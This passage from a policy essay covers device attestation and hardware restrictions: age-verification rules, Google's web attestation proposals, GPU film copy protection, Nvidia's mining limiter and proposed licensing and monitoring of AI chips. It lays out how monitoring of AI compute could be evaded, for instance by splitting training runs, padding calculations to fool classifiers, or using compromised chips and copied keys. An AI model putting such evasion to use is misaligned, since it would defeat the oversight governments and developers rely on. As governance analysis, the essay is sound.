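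The EU project's later documents encourage device checks but still allow methods other than Google's, and they leave much of the decision to whoever runs each app. ageverification.dev's *Going to Production* tells organisations to check the device every time they issue proofs, and gives Android key attestation, Play Integrity and App Attest as examples. But ageverification.dev's *Production Hardening* (2026) describes its controls as things to evaluate, "not a universal release blocker", and warns that strict blocking can exclude legitimate users.

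Under a separate rule in ageverification.dev's *Threat Model*, an issuer must confirm that an app's provider is on a list that the European Commission maintains before giving the app proofs. Someone who compiles the published code herself therefore can't get real proofs, even if her phone passes every hardware check. A Commission recommendation of 29 April 2026 established the wider scheme, but its detailed rules are still in development.

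By August 2026, a maintainer of the EU age verification project was calling hardware-bound attestation "a requirement of this project". Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* pointed out that keeping a key in protected hardware doesn't require a server to approve the whole operating system. The project's threat model is also less strict than the maintainer's wording suggests. It requires hardware key storage on phones that have it, but accepts some risk on older phones because excluding them would be worse.

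The forum post *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (anon90632643, 2026) quotes GrapheneOS's response that hardware attestation "won't achieve anything when it comes to age verification". According to the threat model, an adult sitting beside a child can always pass the check for the child, but checking the app and phone has a narrower benefit. If criminals pay adults to enrol on other people's behalf, each enrolment supplies only one real phone instead of hundreds of simulated ones, which makes organised abuse less profitable.

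Italy goes further than the EU project. Its *Wallet Solution Requirements* oblige the provider of a digital identity wallet to check the app's integrity periodically, using the most secure method that the operating system's maker offers. They name Play Integrity and App Attest as examples.

Germany's planned wallet relies mainly on Android's hardware attestation. Wildenhain's *EUDI Wallet & Linux Phones* quotes a May 2026 statement by the interior ministry that it will leave out Play Integrity if an evaluation finds no significant additional security benefit. The ministry wants to check phones because, in practice, nobody has certified their key storage or operating systems against attack, and researchers have found serious flaws in both. BMI's *MDVM Concept* therefore proposes monitoring known vulnerabilities in users' phones. The concern is reasonable for an identity document, and hardware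 attestation can provide the phone's update status without Google's verdict. Using it instead would allow the wallet to support GrapheneOS, but only if the wallet's operators also accepted GrapheneOS's keys.

Waag, a Dutch research institute, makes a similar argument about hardware attestation. It says that governments using Play Integrity reinforce a monopoly they claim to oppose, and that Google's conditions violate the EU's Digital Markets Act.

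The evidence for Brazil is weaker. In *Apple and Google are bringing hardware attestation to the web*, Wexler quotes a user who wrote that the government's gov.br app requires Play Integrity and offers no alternative. Wexler also lists Australia's myGov and Singapore's Singpass among the apps that the GrapheneOS project says block its operating system. These reports describe how individual apps behave and don't establish that Brazilian law or policy requires the check.

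Such rules can also affect people on PCs. In a reply to GrapheneOS's thread, a user in Germany said they could not log in to a healthcare provider's website from a desktop computer without the provider's app on an Android or Apple phone.

### The proposal that Google withdrew

A website normally can't verify what a browser reports about itself, so people got past MSN's ban on rival browsers by changing what theirs reported. In 2023 engineers working on Google's Chrome browser proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would let a website ask the browser for a signed statement about the device and software in use. A trusted "attester" on that platform would supply the statement. The original notice, *Intent to Prototype*, targeted Chrome on phones first, along with WebView, the component that Android apps use to display web pages.

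Google wanted to help websites detect bots and fraud. According to 9to5Google, the targets included fake social media engagement, automated advertising traffic, mass account creation, password guessing and cheating in web games. Critics compared the plan to copy protection for the whole web. Because Chrome was so widely used, websites might have started to refuse visitors without a statement.

Google (2023) announced in November that the Chrome team had heard the feedback and was no longer considering the proposal. It would instead test a narrower feature for media players embedded in Android apps. A colleague signing as Rick replied that the team had designed Chrome's process for new features to be "safe to fail".

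Other forms of web attestation remained after Google withdrew its Web Environment Integrity API. Thomas Claburn, quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), noted that Apple had already released Private Access Tokens, its own attestation scheme for the web. He thought them less worrying because Apple's Safari browser had a much smaller market share than Chrome.

### The phone that vouches for the PC

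reCAPTCHA is the Google service behind many of the "prove you're human" puzzles on websites. In April 2026 Google expanded it into a wider anti-fraud product and introduced a new test, as heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* reported. When the system suspects a visitor, it can replace the picture puzzle with a QR code to scan with a phone. Google requires an Android phone with a recent version of Google Play Services, or an iPhone or iPad with iOS 15 or later. Someone using Linux on a desktop PC may therefore need a phone with Google's or Apple's software to get into a website.

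The case for a new test is strong. InfoQ (2026) argues that fixed puzzles can no longer reliably tell people from AI-driven bots. Google Cloud intends the QR code to make automated fraud "economically unviable", presumably because an attacker would need real phones as well as software. But Google also warns about bots that borrow results from real phones, which suggests that some attackers will use real phones despite the expense.

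GrapheneOS objected that Google was extending a hardware requirement to Windows and desktop Linux. It acknowledged that the test currently works on GrapheneOS if the user installs Google Play in a restricted compartment, so the test does not yet seem to require a certified operating system. GrapheneOS worries that Google could add that requirement later. People with neither an Android phone nor an iPhone can't pass even the current test.

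PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived help page showing that Google already required Play Services for this test in October 2025. The requirement drew wide attention only in May 2026, after a Reddit user pointed out the page, as Android Authority reported. In March the page had opened by telling users that they needed a compatible phone. By July Google had added a notice above that statement, calling the test experimental and telling people who couldn't complete it to use a visual or audio challenge instead. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* (2026) still described the QR code as a preview on 24 July.

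The criticism may have prompted that notice, although Google may have planned it anyway. The phone test survived while Web Environment Integrity didn't, and one likely reason is that the 2023 proposal was easier to oppose. Google had published it for comment as a new browser feature and sought agreement from the wider web community, so critics knew what they were opposing and where to object.

The phone test needs no new browser feature and no agreement on a standard. Google Cloud moved existing reCAPTCHA customers to the new product automatically, and websites can set their own rules for when a challenge appears. Opponents would have to persuade Google to drop a commercial service or persuade many websites not to use it. The comparison suggests that public resistance works better against an open proposal than against a feature added to an existing service, though two cases are limited evidence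 and Google is still developing the second. For now, a desktop user without a suitable phone can complete a visual or audio challenge instead. If those challenges disappeared, she could lose access to a website without any change to her PC or browser.

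## Graphics cards that restrict their owners: film copy protection and Nvidia's mining limiter

Stallman and Anderson expected films to play only on approved software or a single computer. Something close to that has happened, mostly without the TPM. Streaming services reserve their sharpest picture for PCs that can keep a decrypted film away from the rest of the machine, and on most PCs the graphics processor, or GPU, does this. The GPU, which draws everything on the screen, also does most of the arithmetic when someone runs an AI model at home, so the limits manufacturers have already built into it are a useful guide to how they could restrict AI.

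### How a film gets its key

The three main copy protection systems are Google's Widevine, Apple's FairPlay and Microsoft's PlayReady. Microsoft's *License Acquisition* describes how PlayReady works. The film's distributor combines a secret seed with an identifier to produce a key, then encrypts the film with that key. The customer's file contains the identifier and the address of a licence server, but not the key.

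When she presses play, the PC checks whether it already has a licence. If not, it sends the server a request containing the identifier and information about the device. The server regenerates the same key from the seed and the identifier, then encrypts it so that only that device can recover it. The licence can also carry rules, such as an expiry date or a maximum number of viewings.

The device needs a certificate to take part. Microsoft's *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority* explains that the company owns the top-level certificates and can revoke the ones it has issued. Level 2000 certificates are for protection in software, and level 3000 certificates are for protection in hardware.

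For level 3000, Microsoft requires a secret key unique to each device and a protected area that no outside software can read. Intercepting the video must also be so hard that a typical consumer, even with professional hardware tools and instructions, would risk serious damage to the product or personal injury. Companies can review their own products against these rules.

The protected area is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields its contents from the rest of the machine. Phones usually have one in the main processor. Garrett (2025) explained in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM* that most PCs have no standard equivalent, so the GPU protects the film instead. It keeps the keys and the decrypted frames in memory that Windows can't read, and adds the film to the picture only as it goes out to the monitor, so a screenshot shows a black window.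 Garrett could find no public documentation of what a graphics driver has to do for this, so outsiders know less about the PC version than about the licences.

The result is close to what Palladium's designers intended, since the licence server has to trust only the protected part of the PC.

### Blaming the wrong chip

Garrett was answering the Free Software Foundation, the campaign group Stallman founded. It had claimed that most big streaming services use the TPM to decrypt video, and suggested that this was why Microsoft required one for Windows 11. Garrett called the claim "100% wrong" and knew of no streaming service that used a TPM in any way.

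A TPM can decrypt data, but it can't communicate with the GPU, so it would have to return the decrypted film to Windows, where the owner could copy it. It is also far too slow, and Garrett doubted that any TPM on the market could keep up with an ordinary high-definition stream. A service could in principle demand a quote from the TPM to check that the operating system would protect the film. In an earlier thread, mjg59 said that nobody did this, and that it would be more fragile and easier to get round than what the services already had.

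Garrett didn't claim to know why Microsoft required the TPM, and he wasn't sure the benefits justified shutting out older PCs. He complained that campaigners had spent years focused on the TPM while GPU makers quietly built restrictions that do limit people's freedom and work just as well on a PC without a TPM.

### What paying viewers put up with

Netflix plays in 4K, its highest resolution, only if the PC's browser, operating system, graphics hardware and any external monitor all qualify. Until 2026, Windows users had to watch it in Microsoft's Edge browser. In August, Android Authority's *Netflix quietly unlocked 4K in Chrome* (2026) reported that Chrome also worked on an up-to-date Windows 11 PC with a supported GPU or processor. Chrome had gained access to PlayReady's hardware level, according to Axinom's *Hardware-backed DRM in Chrome on Windows*. An external monitor must support version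 2.2 of HDCP, which encrypts the signal in the cable. 9to5Google noted that the change didn't extend to Chrome on Windows 10, macOS or desktop Linux. Someone who switches a qualifying PC to Linux therefore loses 4K in Chrome, even though the hardware is the same.

Even a PC that qualifies can fail to play a film. Microsoft's *Hardware DRM* warns that the check covers every connected monitor. If a licence requires HDCP and an old second monitor lacks it, the film won't play even on the newer monitor, although it would with software protection.

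Licences stored on the PC are also tied to the graphics card. If the owner replaces the card, the player has to get new licences for films it could already play. Microsoft tells developers this is rare enough that they may prefer to deal with the support calls.

### Has it stopped copying?

Garrett wrote that nearly all software protection is at least somewhat broken, and that copies of new shows appear online soon after release. Hardware protection has worked better, but it isn't secure either. In July 2019, 4K copies of several Netflix titles spread across pirate sites, including the whole third season of Stranger Things a day after its release. TorrentFreak's *“Stranger Things” Leaks Suggest Netflix 4K May Have Been Breached* noted that such copies were unusual, and nobody had confirmed how the pirates made them.

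In July 2025, TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* reported that someone had published level 2000 and level 3000 PlayReady certificates on GitHub, a site for sharing code. With a level 3000 certificate, a pirate's software could pass as approved hardware and obtain the keys to 4K films. Microsoft had GitHub, which it owns, remove the level 3000 certificates. Its takedown notice didn't mention the level 2000 ones, which were still online when TorrentFreak published. Amazon suspended the accounts of customers it accused of bypassing its copy protection, so people who use leaked certificates run some risk of being caught.

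The streaming services' biggest shows still reach pirate sites. All ten shows in TorrentFreak's *‘Stranger Things’ Is The Most Pirated TV Show of 2025* (2025) came from streaming services. The list doesn't give the resolution of the pirated copies. Many of them may have come from streams with weaker protection, and hardware protection may still delay or reduce copying in 4K.

Copy protection is hard because one person who records a film can defeat it. Even if the GPU stops almost every customer from recording, anyone can then download that person's copy as an ordinary video file that needs no licence, so the restrictions apply only to people who pay.

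### A card that slows down for one kind of work

Nvidia's mining limiter restricted what people could calculate with their own cards. Until 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, in which computers compete to find a number that produces a suitable hash. Graphics cards had a high hash rate, which is the number of guesses made per second, and in early 2021 miners were buying so many cards that gamers struggled to find one.

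On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver, the software the operating system uses to control the card, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm. Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards, called CMP, with no display outputs. The CMP cards used chips that didn't meet the standard for gaming cards, so Nvidia said they wouldn't reduce the supply for gamers.

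Nvidia also said it was not limiting cards it had already sold (PC Gamer, *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*). Buyers of the RTX 3060 therefore knew about the restriction before they paid, which makes the limit easier to defend than one added later by an update. But it also applied to a gamer who wanted to mine overnight to pay off her card, and it let Nvidia charge separately for mining, which its gaming cards could already do.

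Nvidia told journalists that its mining limiter was "not just a driver thing". A limit in the driver alone would have been easy to remove by editing the driver. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the limiter relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware stored on the card. Nvidia didn't publish the details, but the handshake was presumably meant to fail if someone altered the driver or the firmware, which would stop the card from mining at full speed.

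### Nvidia's own driver removes the limit

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. By the middle of March, miners were running it at full speed. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, wrote on 16 March that earlier reports of a hack had been mistaken, because those miners were producing a different currency, Ravencoin. The new reports were true, because Nvidia had released a test driver, version 470.05, that left out part of the limiter. Notebookcheck put the card's speed at 25 million hashes a second with the limit and between 45 and 50 million without it.

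Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies were still easy to find. Nobody had needed to break the handshake, because the driver was Nvidia's own. A handshake that confirms where a driver came from can't guarantee that the driver applies the rule. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* called the incident a prime example of software security being only as strong as its weakest link.

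Nvidia couldn't easily take the faulty driver back from people who had it, so it released a new version of the limiter, required on RTX 3060 cards shipped from the middle of May. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* explained that the new cards would not work with the faulty driver. People who already owned an RTX 3060 could keep that driver and go on mining. Nvidia also put the limiter on newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*.

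Developers of mining software later found ways to recover part of the lost speed, and in 2022 they recovered all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer served a purpose.

The limiter may still have helped gamers for a while. A miner considering a card in the summer of 2021 couldn't count on a bypass, and at half speed the card would take about twice as long to pay for itself, or longer after electricity costs. Unlike copy protection, the limiter also had to be defeated separately on every card, though that becomes easy once somebody publishes a program to do it.

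### Why mining was easy to recognise

Nvidia didn't say which attributes its driver looked for, but Ethereum mining has an obvious one in the way it uses memory. Its designers wanted to stop people from building specialised mining chips, so they made each guess depend on fetching data from a table that by 2021 was more than 4 gigabytes in size. A single guess takes 64 reads of 128 bytes each, from places in the table that are effectively random. That makes 8,192 bytes per guess. At 45 million guesses a second, the card has to read about 369 gigabytes a second, slightly more than the RTX 3060's rated maximum of 360. (Miners often ran the memory faster than its rating.)

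Hardly anything else on a home PC reads memory in this way for hours at a time, so the limiter could slow mining without slowing games. This mattered to Nvidia because a false alarm would have halved the speed of a customer's game. The test was also narrow, and the miners Tyson described could apparently mine Ravencoin, which uses a different algorithm, without any hack.

### Why AI is harder to recognise

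Language models don't have such a convenient signature. They consist mostly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and arranged in grids called matrices. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the GPU multiplies these matrices by lists of numbers that represent the text so far.

Games use the same matrix arithmetic as language models. When Nvidia announced the mining limiter, it also advertised DLSS, its AI upscaling, which draws a game at low resolution and uses a neural network to fill in the detail. A GPU that multiplies the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) by the list (4, 5) gets (13, 15), whether the numbers stand for words or colours. Since 2025 DLSS has used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

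A detector would have to look at how a program uses the card over time.

| Work | Main arithmetic | Use of memory | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum mining | Hashing | Small random reads from a table of several gigabytes | Continuous, for hours or days |
| Upscaling in a game | Matrix multiplication | A small network and the current image | A few thousandths of a second per frame, between drawing tasks |
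| Language model with one user | Matrix multiplication | Several gigabytes of weights, read again for each token | Seconds or minutes per answer |
| Image generator | Matrix multiplication | Several gigabytes of weights, read again for each step | Seconds or minutes per picture |

This would probably be enough to tell a chatbot from upscaling. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes. An RTX 3060 can read that at most 90 times a second, which limits it to about 90 tokens a second. A driver could detect a program that kept reading the same 4 gigabytes in the same order while drawing nothing.

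It would have much more trouble telling the chatbot from an image generator, a speech transcription program or a scientific simulation. A game might also run a small language model to voice its characters. Such a detector couldn't separate a banned model from a permitted one with the same design, since both would perform the same operations in the same order and differ only in their weights. To avoid detection, a developer could also break the work into smaller pieces or mix it with other tasks.

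Doing so would reduce speed somewhat, but speed matters less here than it did in mining. A miner whose card runs at half speed earns half as much and may lose money. Someone using a chatbot at home gets the same answer at 45 tokens a second as at 90, and 45 is still much faster than they can read. A limiter copied from Nvidia's would therefore discourage a business that sells AI services from racks of gaming cards more than a person running one model on one card.

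Film copy protection doesn't require the GPU to recognise a film, because the film arrives encrypted and can't be played without a key from a licence server. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are distributed unencrypted, so there is no key to withhold.

### The cards made for China

Nvidia has also reduced the AI performance of some gaming cards without trying to detect AI workloads. In January 2025 it launched the GeForce RTX 5090 D, a version of the RTX 5090 for China designed to comply with US export rules. It has as many general-purpose cores as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia rates its AI performance at 2,375 trillion operations a second, about 29 per cent less than the RTX 5090's 3,352 trillion.

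A lower limit on arithmetic speed applies to every program, so disguising a program doesn't help. The limit matters most for training and for serving many users at once. When one person runs a chatbot, its speed usually depends on how fast the card can read the model's weights from memory, and the 5090 D kept the full memory speed of the original 5090. Its successor, the 5090 D V2, has slower memory and less of it, 24 gigabytes instead of 32. That affects home users more directly, because an owner whose model needs 28 gigabytes must compress it further, choose a smaller one or keep part of it in the PC's much slower main memory.

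## Attestation and licensing proposed for data-centre AI chips

Nvidia's mining limiter slowed a card without reporting its owner's activity to anyone. Nvidia's data-centre chips, unlike its gaming cards, support remote attestation, which Nvidia developed so that businesses could rent chips without having to trust the company that owns them. Since 2024, policy researchers have proposed using the same parts to let governments check on the owners of AI chips and, in some designs, to slow or stop a chip whose owner breaks the rules.

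### Renting a chip without trusting its owner

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records with an AI model on a rented server. Normally, an administrator at the cloud company could read the records from the server's memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the hospital's software in a TEE. On the main processor, the TEE is a "confidential virtual machine", a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the cloud company's software never holds.

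The protection also has to cover the GPU. Nvidia introduced this with the H100, part of its Hopper generation, and kept it in the Blackwell chips that followed. Nvidia had published few specifications, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out how the H100's protection operates from patents, presentations and their own experiments. The virtual machine and the GPU first agree on encryption keys. The virtual machine then puts encrypted data in shared memory, where the cloud company can see it but can't decrypt it. The GPU decrypts the data inside a protected region of its own memory.

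A fake GPU, or one with altered firmware, would defeat these protections, so the GPU has to attest before it receives any records. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip, much like a TPM's endorsement key. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It then creates a separate attestation key and certifies it with the permanent one.

The verifier runs in the hospital's virtual machine. It follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the others. It also checks with Nvidia whether any of them has been revoked. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurements of items such as its firmware and configuration. The verifier downloads Nvidia's list of acceptable values for that version of the firmware and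 driver, and fails the GPU if any measurement doesn't match.

The hospital can leave this comparison to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Intel's own verification service checks only the main processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia. So Nvidia designs the chip, signs its firmware, decides which versions are acceptable and often does the comparison as well.

The GPU's report doesn't identify the AI model or the data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes pairing the report with a quote from the main processor, which covers the software that the virtual machine started with. If both pass verification, the owner of a secret can release it to the machine. Nvidia's example of such a secret is the decryption key for an AI model. This lets a developer run a model in another company's data centre without letting that company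 copy it. Film distributors get similar protection when a licence server releases a key only to an approved GPU.

### The chips that can't attest

Nvidia's previous generation, Ampere, had only a proof of concept, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, has a Blackwell GPU but doesn't support confidential computing, according to another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) notes that Nvidia's system doesn't serve people who rent consumer Blackwell cards.

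The gap may be partly a commercial choice. Nvidia's release notes list the RTX PRO 6000 server card as supported, and it uses the same underlying chip design as the RTX 5090 gaming card. But Nvidia's system also requires a main processor with Intel's or AMD's server-grade memory protection, so changing the graphics card in a gaming PC would not be enough.

Alpay and Alpay found a way to identify a GPU without any of this. A GPU has many small processing units at different distances from its memory, so each one takes a slightly different time to read a given region. An ordinary program can measure and map those delays. During a six-hour run at full load on an RTX 5090, the delays typically varied by only 0.09 of a clock cycle. The maps distinguished that card from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but the two are different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that two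 cards of the same model also differ.

A gaming card might therefore be recognisable even though it has no attestation key that Nvidia supports for this purpose. The map proves nothing about the card's firmware or current calculations, and the owner can refuse to run the test.

### Fleet Intelligence

Owners can use attestation to check their own chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data centres, became generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026). The owner installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data on temperature, power, errors and chip usage to Nvidia's cloud service.

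Once a day, or whenever the owner asks, the program also sends the GPU's signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service and gets back a pass or a fail, which appears on the owner's dashboard. Nvidia offers these integrity checks on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, while Hopper chips support only the rest of the service. A failure doesn't restrict the chip, because the program can only read information. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can confirm what it collects.

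Owners can download reports of each chip's status, which a regulator or insurer could ask to see. Tom's Hardware reported before the launch that Nvidia's software could also estimate a chip's location, which would help the US government detect smuggling, but that Nvidia had not formally confirmed this.

### Checking a server and checking its owner

In the hospital's case, the company that owns the chip is the one under suspicion. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for such servers, says the GPU verifies that its firmware has not been "tampered with by the device owner". The cloud company accepts this check because it attracts customers.

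To check whether the same company was obeying a limit on AI training, a government would need a key that the owner can't read, a report that the owner can't edit and a list of acceptable values. The chip and its manufacturer already supply all three for the hospital. The government would also need a meter or classifier that discloses something about the work, because confidential computing normally hides it from everyone except the customer.

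The larger difference is that a cloud company can refuse one customer's conditions and look for another customer, but it can't refuse a government's. If it fails an official check, it might lose the use of its own hardware. The owner of a home computer is usually also its user. She benefits if her laptop can check the server that handles her private conversations with an AI model, but if she runs the model on her own graphics card, a similar check could let someone else supervise her.

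### What researchers have proposed

The main proposals differ in whether the chip merely reports something or also enforces a rule.

| Proposal | What the chip proves or checks | Who judges | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence | That the owner has a valid, unused permit | The chip, using the issuer's public key | The chip slows down or stops |
| Compute accounting | How much work the chip has done | A regulator or auditor | An inquiry or a penalty |
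| Cluster limit | Which other chips are connected to it | The chips themselves | They refuse to exchange data |
| Location check | That it can answer a distant server quickly | A regulator | An inquiry, or loss of use if the chip also needs a licence |
| Flexible guarantee | What it has done and which rules it will follow | The parties to an agreement | The chip refuses the forbidden work |
| Monitoring in a TEE | Which software runs and filters an AI model | The user's device and an auditor | The device doesn't connect, or the auditor reports a breach |

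Two American research organisations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), set out much of this agenda in early 2024. RAND's report proposed selling chips in fixed groups that could communicate quickly only with one another and requiring licences that expire. CNAS (2024) suggested starting with firmware updates for chips already due for export to countries with a high risk of smuggling. The updates would add a simple operating licence tied to the terms of the export licence, while researchers worked on stronger hardware. That December, a second CNAS report recommended exempting exported chips from new restrictions if they had approved security features, which would give manufacturers a reason to develop them.

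### A licence that runs out

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, surveyed the options after a workshop with hardware security researchers. They divide an offline licence into three parts: a signed permit, a meter that records how much of it the owner has used, and a throttle that limits the chip once the permit is used up. The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers or electricity. They report that Petrie, who designed one such scheme, argues for counting clock cycles, which are easy to track and fairly hard to falsify.

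Suppose a chip runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Thirty days of continuous use comes to 3,888 trillion cycles, so the issuer signs a permit for that many cycles. The permit includes the chip's identity and a serial number, in this case 12. The chip checks the signature with a public key that nobody can alter. It also checks that the permit is for the right chip and has a higher number than the last permit it accepted.

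| Day | Event | Trillion cycles left | Last licence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chip accepts licence 12 | 3,888 | 12 |
| 10 | The owner tries to load licence 12 again, and the chip rejects it | 2,592 | 12 |
| 20 | The owner applies for licence 13 | 1,296 | 12 |
| 30 | Licence 13 hasn't arrived, so the chip slows to a tenth of its speed | 0 | 12 |
| 33 | The owner loads licence 13, and the chip returns to full speed | 3,888 | 13 |

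Because of the three-day delay, the owner loses 2.7 days of work on this chip, or 27,000 chip-days in a data centre with 10,000 of them. Shorter licences would protect better against theft. A thief who took the chip on day 10 could use it for another 20 days under a 30-day licence, but for at most a day under a one-day licence. But with one-day licences, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 new licences every day instead of every month, and O'Gara and colleagues list issuing them on that scale among the unsolved problems.

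The chip can check the licence without an internet connection, so an owner could carry licences into an isolated data centre on a memory stick. The chip also does not have to recognise AI, a task at which a detector on a gaming card would fail. Its meter counts every cycle, so a weather forecast uses up the licence as fast as a language model does.

O'Gara and colleagues compare the method to Secure Boot, which PC owners can usually turn off. A chip licence would be pointless if the owner could do the same. They also mention a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions already in a processor they own.

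### Is that a kill switch?

An issuer could disable a chip by not renewing its licence, so many owners would regard the licence as a kill switch. When Nvidia announced its fleet software in December 2025, it wrote that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It emphasised that customers would install the software by choice and that the software couldn't change how a GPU operated.

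The statement is compatible with everything Nvidia has said about Fleet Intelligence. Even a location estimate wouldn't contradict it if the estimate came from software rather than a tracking device in the chip. But the statement describes the chips Nvidia sells now and doesn't rule out adding a licence later. Nvidia's GPUs run only firmware Nvidia has signed, and CNAS proposed delivering the first licences by firmware update. Nvidia could perhaps add a basic licence to some existing chips this way if their owners installed the update. It would have a commercial reason to resist, since a foreign customer may avoid a chip that another country's government can switch off.

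### Counting the work and limiting the connections

Compute accounting would interfere less with owners. The chip would sign a count of the work it had done, so that a developer could show that a model had stayed below a legal threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. At its full rated AI speed, one RTX 5090 would take more than 900 years to reach that total, so a threshold this high concerns data centres with many chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that owners might divide a training run among several data centres to hide its size, or add irrelevant calculations so that monitoring software doesn't classify the run as AI.

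A cluster limit would restrict how many chips can work together at high speed. The manufacturer could fix the group in advance, or each chip could verify its neighbours' identities and communicate with only a permitted number of them. An owner could evade the limit by compromising a few chips, which could then carry results between groups that are supposed to be separate. New training methods that need less communication would also make the limit less effective.

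Location checks, which US legislators have taken up, depend on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives after 0.79 milliseconds must have come from within 79 kilometres. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster than light. But someone who copied the chip's key into another device could have that device answer from an approved location.

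O'Gara and colleagues would leave gaming cards out of government monitoring, but they suggest that chip makers could use the same mechanisms to enforce their own terms. Some customers have bought large numbers of gaming cards and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. In 2023 there were reports of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming cards for data centres. One countermeasure would have the parts of a card check each other's identities and stop working if they were put in a new combination. This would extend the restrictions to consumer hardware for a commercial purpose, and it might also prevent an independent repairer from replacing a faulty part.

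### Rules that can change after the sale

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general mechanism than a cluster limit, which enforces one kind of rule. The proposal was mainly for agreements between countries that don't trust each other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" on the AI chip that generates verifiable statements about what the chip has done and will do.

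If two countries agreed on a maximum size for training runs, for example, each could request proof from the other's chips that they had stayed below the limit and would block larger runs. Ordinary attestation gives assurance only about the present or the past. Assurance that a chip will block larger runs requires a processor that can stop work and that the chip's owner can't remove without making the chip useless.

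Supporters want the rules to be programmable because nobody can predict which AI systems will be dangerous in ten years, and new hardware takes years to develop. That is a good reason for flexibility, but it means the buyer of such a chip can't know what rules it will enforce. Much would depend on who can approve a change. An agreement could require signatures from several governments, so that no single one could rewrite the rules. This would protect the governments from one another, but it would do less to protect a company or a citizen from rules that all the governments supported.

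### Monitoring without reading the conversations

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) calls it "perhaps a false dichotomy" to assume, as many people do, that preventing the misuse of AI means letting someone read users' conversations. Gloria Z wrote the post as a fellow in the governance programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI. The post doesn't necessarily express MIRI's views.

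The proposal is to run the AI model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), together with its access controls, safety filters and audit log. Before a user's app sends anything, it checks an attestation that identifies the exact software running there, then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. This prevents the company that runs the server from reading the conversation, and the user still can't bypass the filters. An auditor makes nearly the same check as the app, so the same mechanism can reassure both the customer and the authority.

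Commercial demand is a large part of the argument. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company called Tinfoil have already built private AI services along these lines. If companies solve the technical problems in order to sell privacy, a regulator could add its own checks to their systems without forcing them to develop a separate one.

Attestation proves only that the software is unaltered. A program that kept a copy of every conversation could also pass, so someone has to examine the code, and companies may not want to publish all of it. The largest models also don't fit in a single TEE. An attestation from one server can't rule out that the company is running the same model without a filter on another, so an auditor would need to account for all the company's chips, which could require the more intrusive mechanisms.

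### Rohlf's comparison with copy protection

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) called the proposals in the RAND and CNAS reports "conceptually very similar" to copy protection. Both rely on a device to enforce rules against the person who has it. The owner has plenty of time to study the device, and a government with a strong interest in AI could spend far more on studying it than film pirates do.

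Rohlf worried most about a flaw that all the chips share. If finding one cost $10 million and it worked on 100,000 chips, the attack would cost $100 per chip, a trivial sum for a data-centre GPU. If the attacker had to extract a different secret from each chip in a laboratory, at $10,000 a chip, the same 100,000 would cost $1 billion. A licensing scheme can survive some attacks on individual chips, but a shared flaw would defeat it everywhere at once. A fix might not help, because owners could refuse to install it, just as miners could keep Nvidia's faulty driver.

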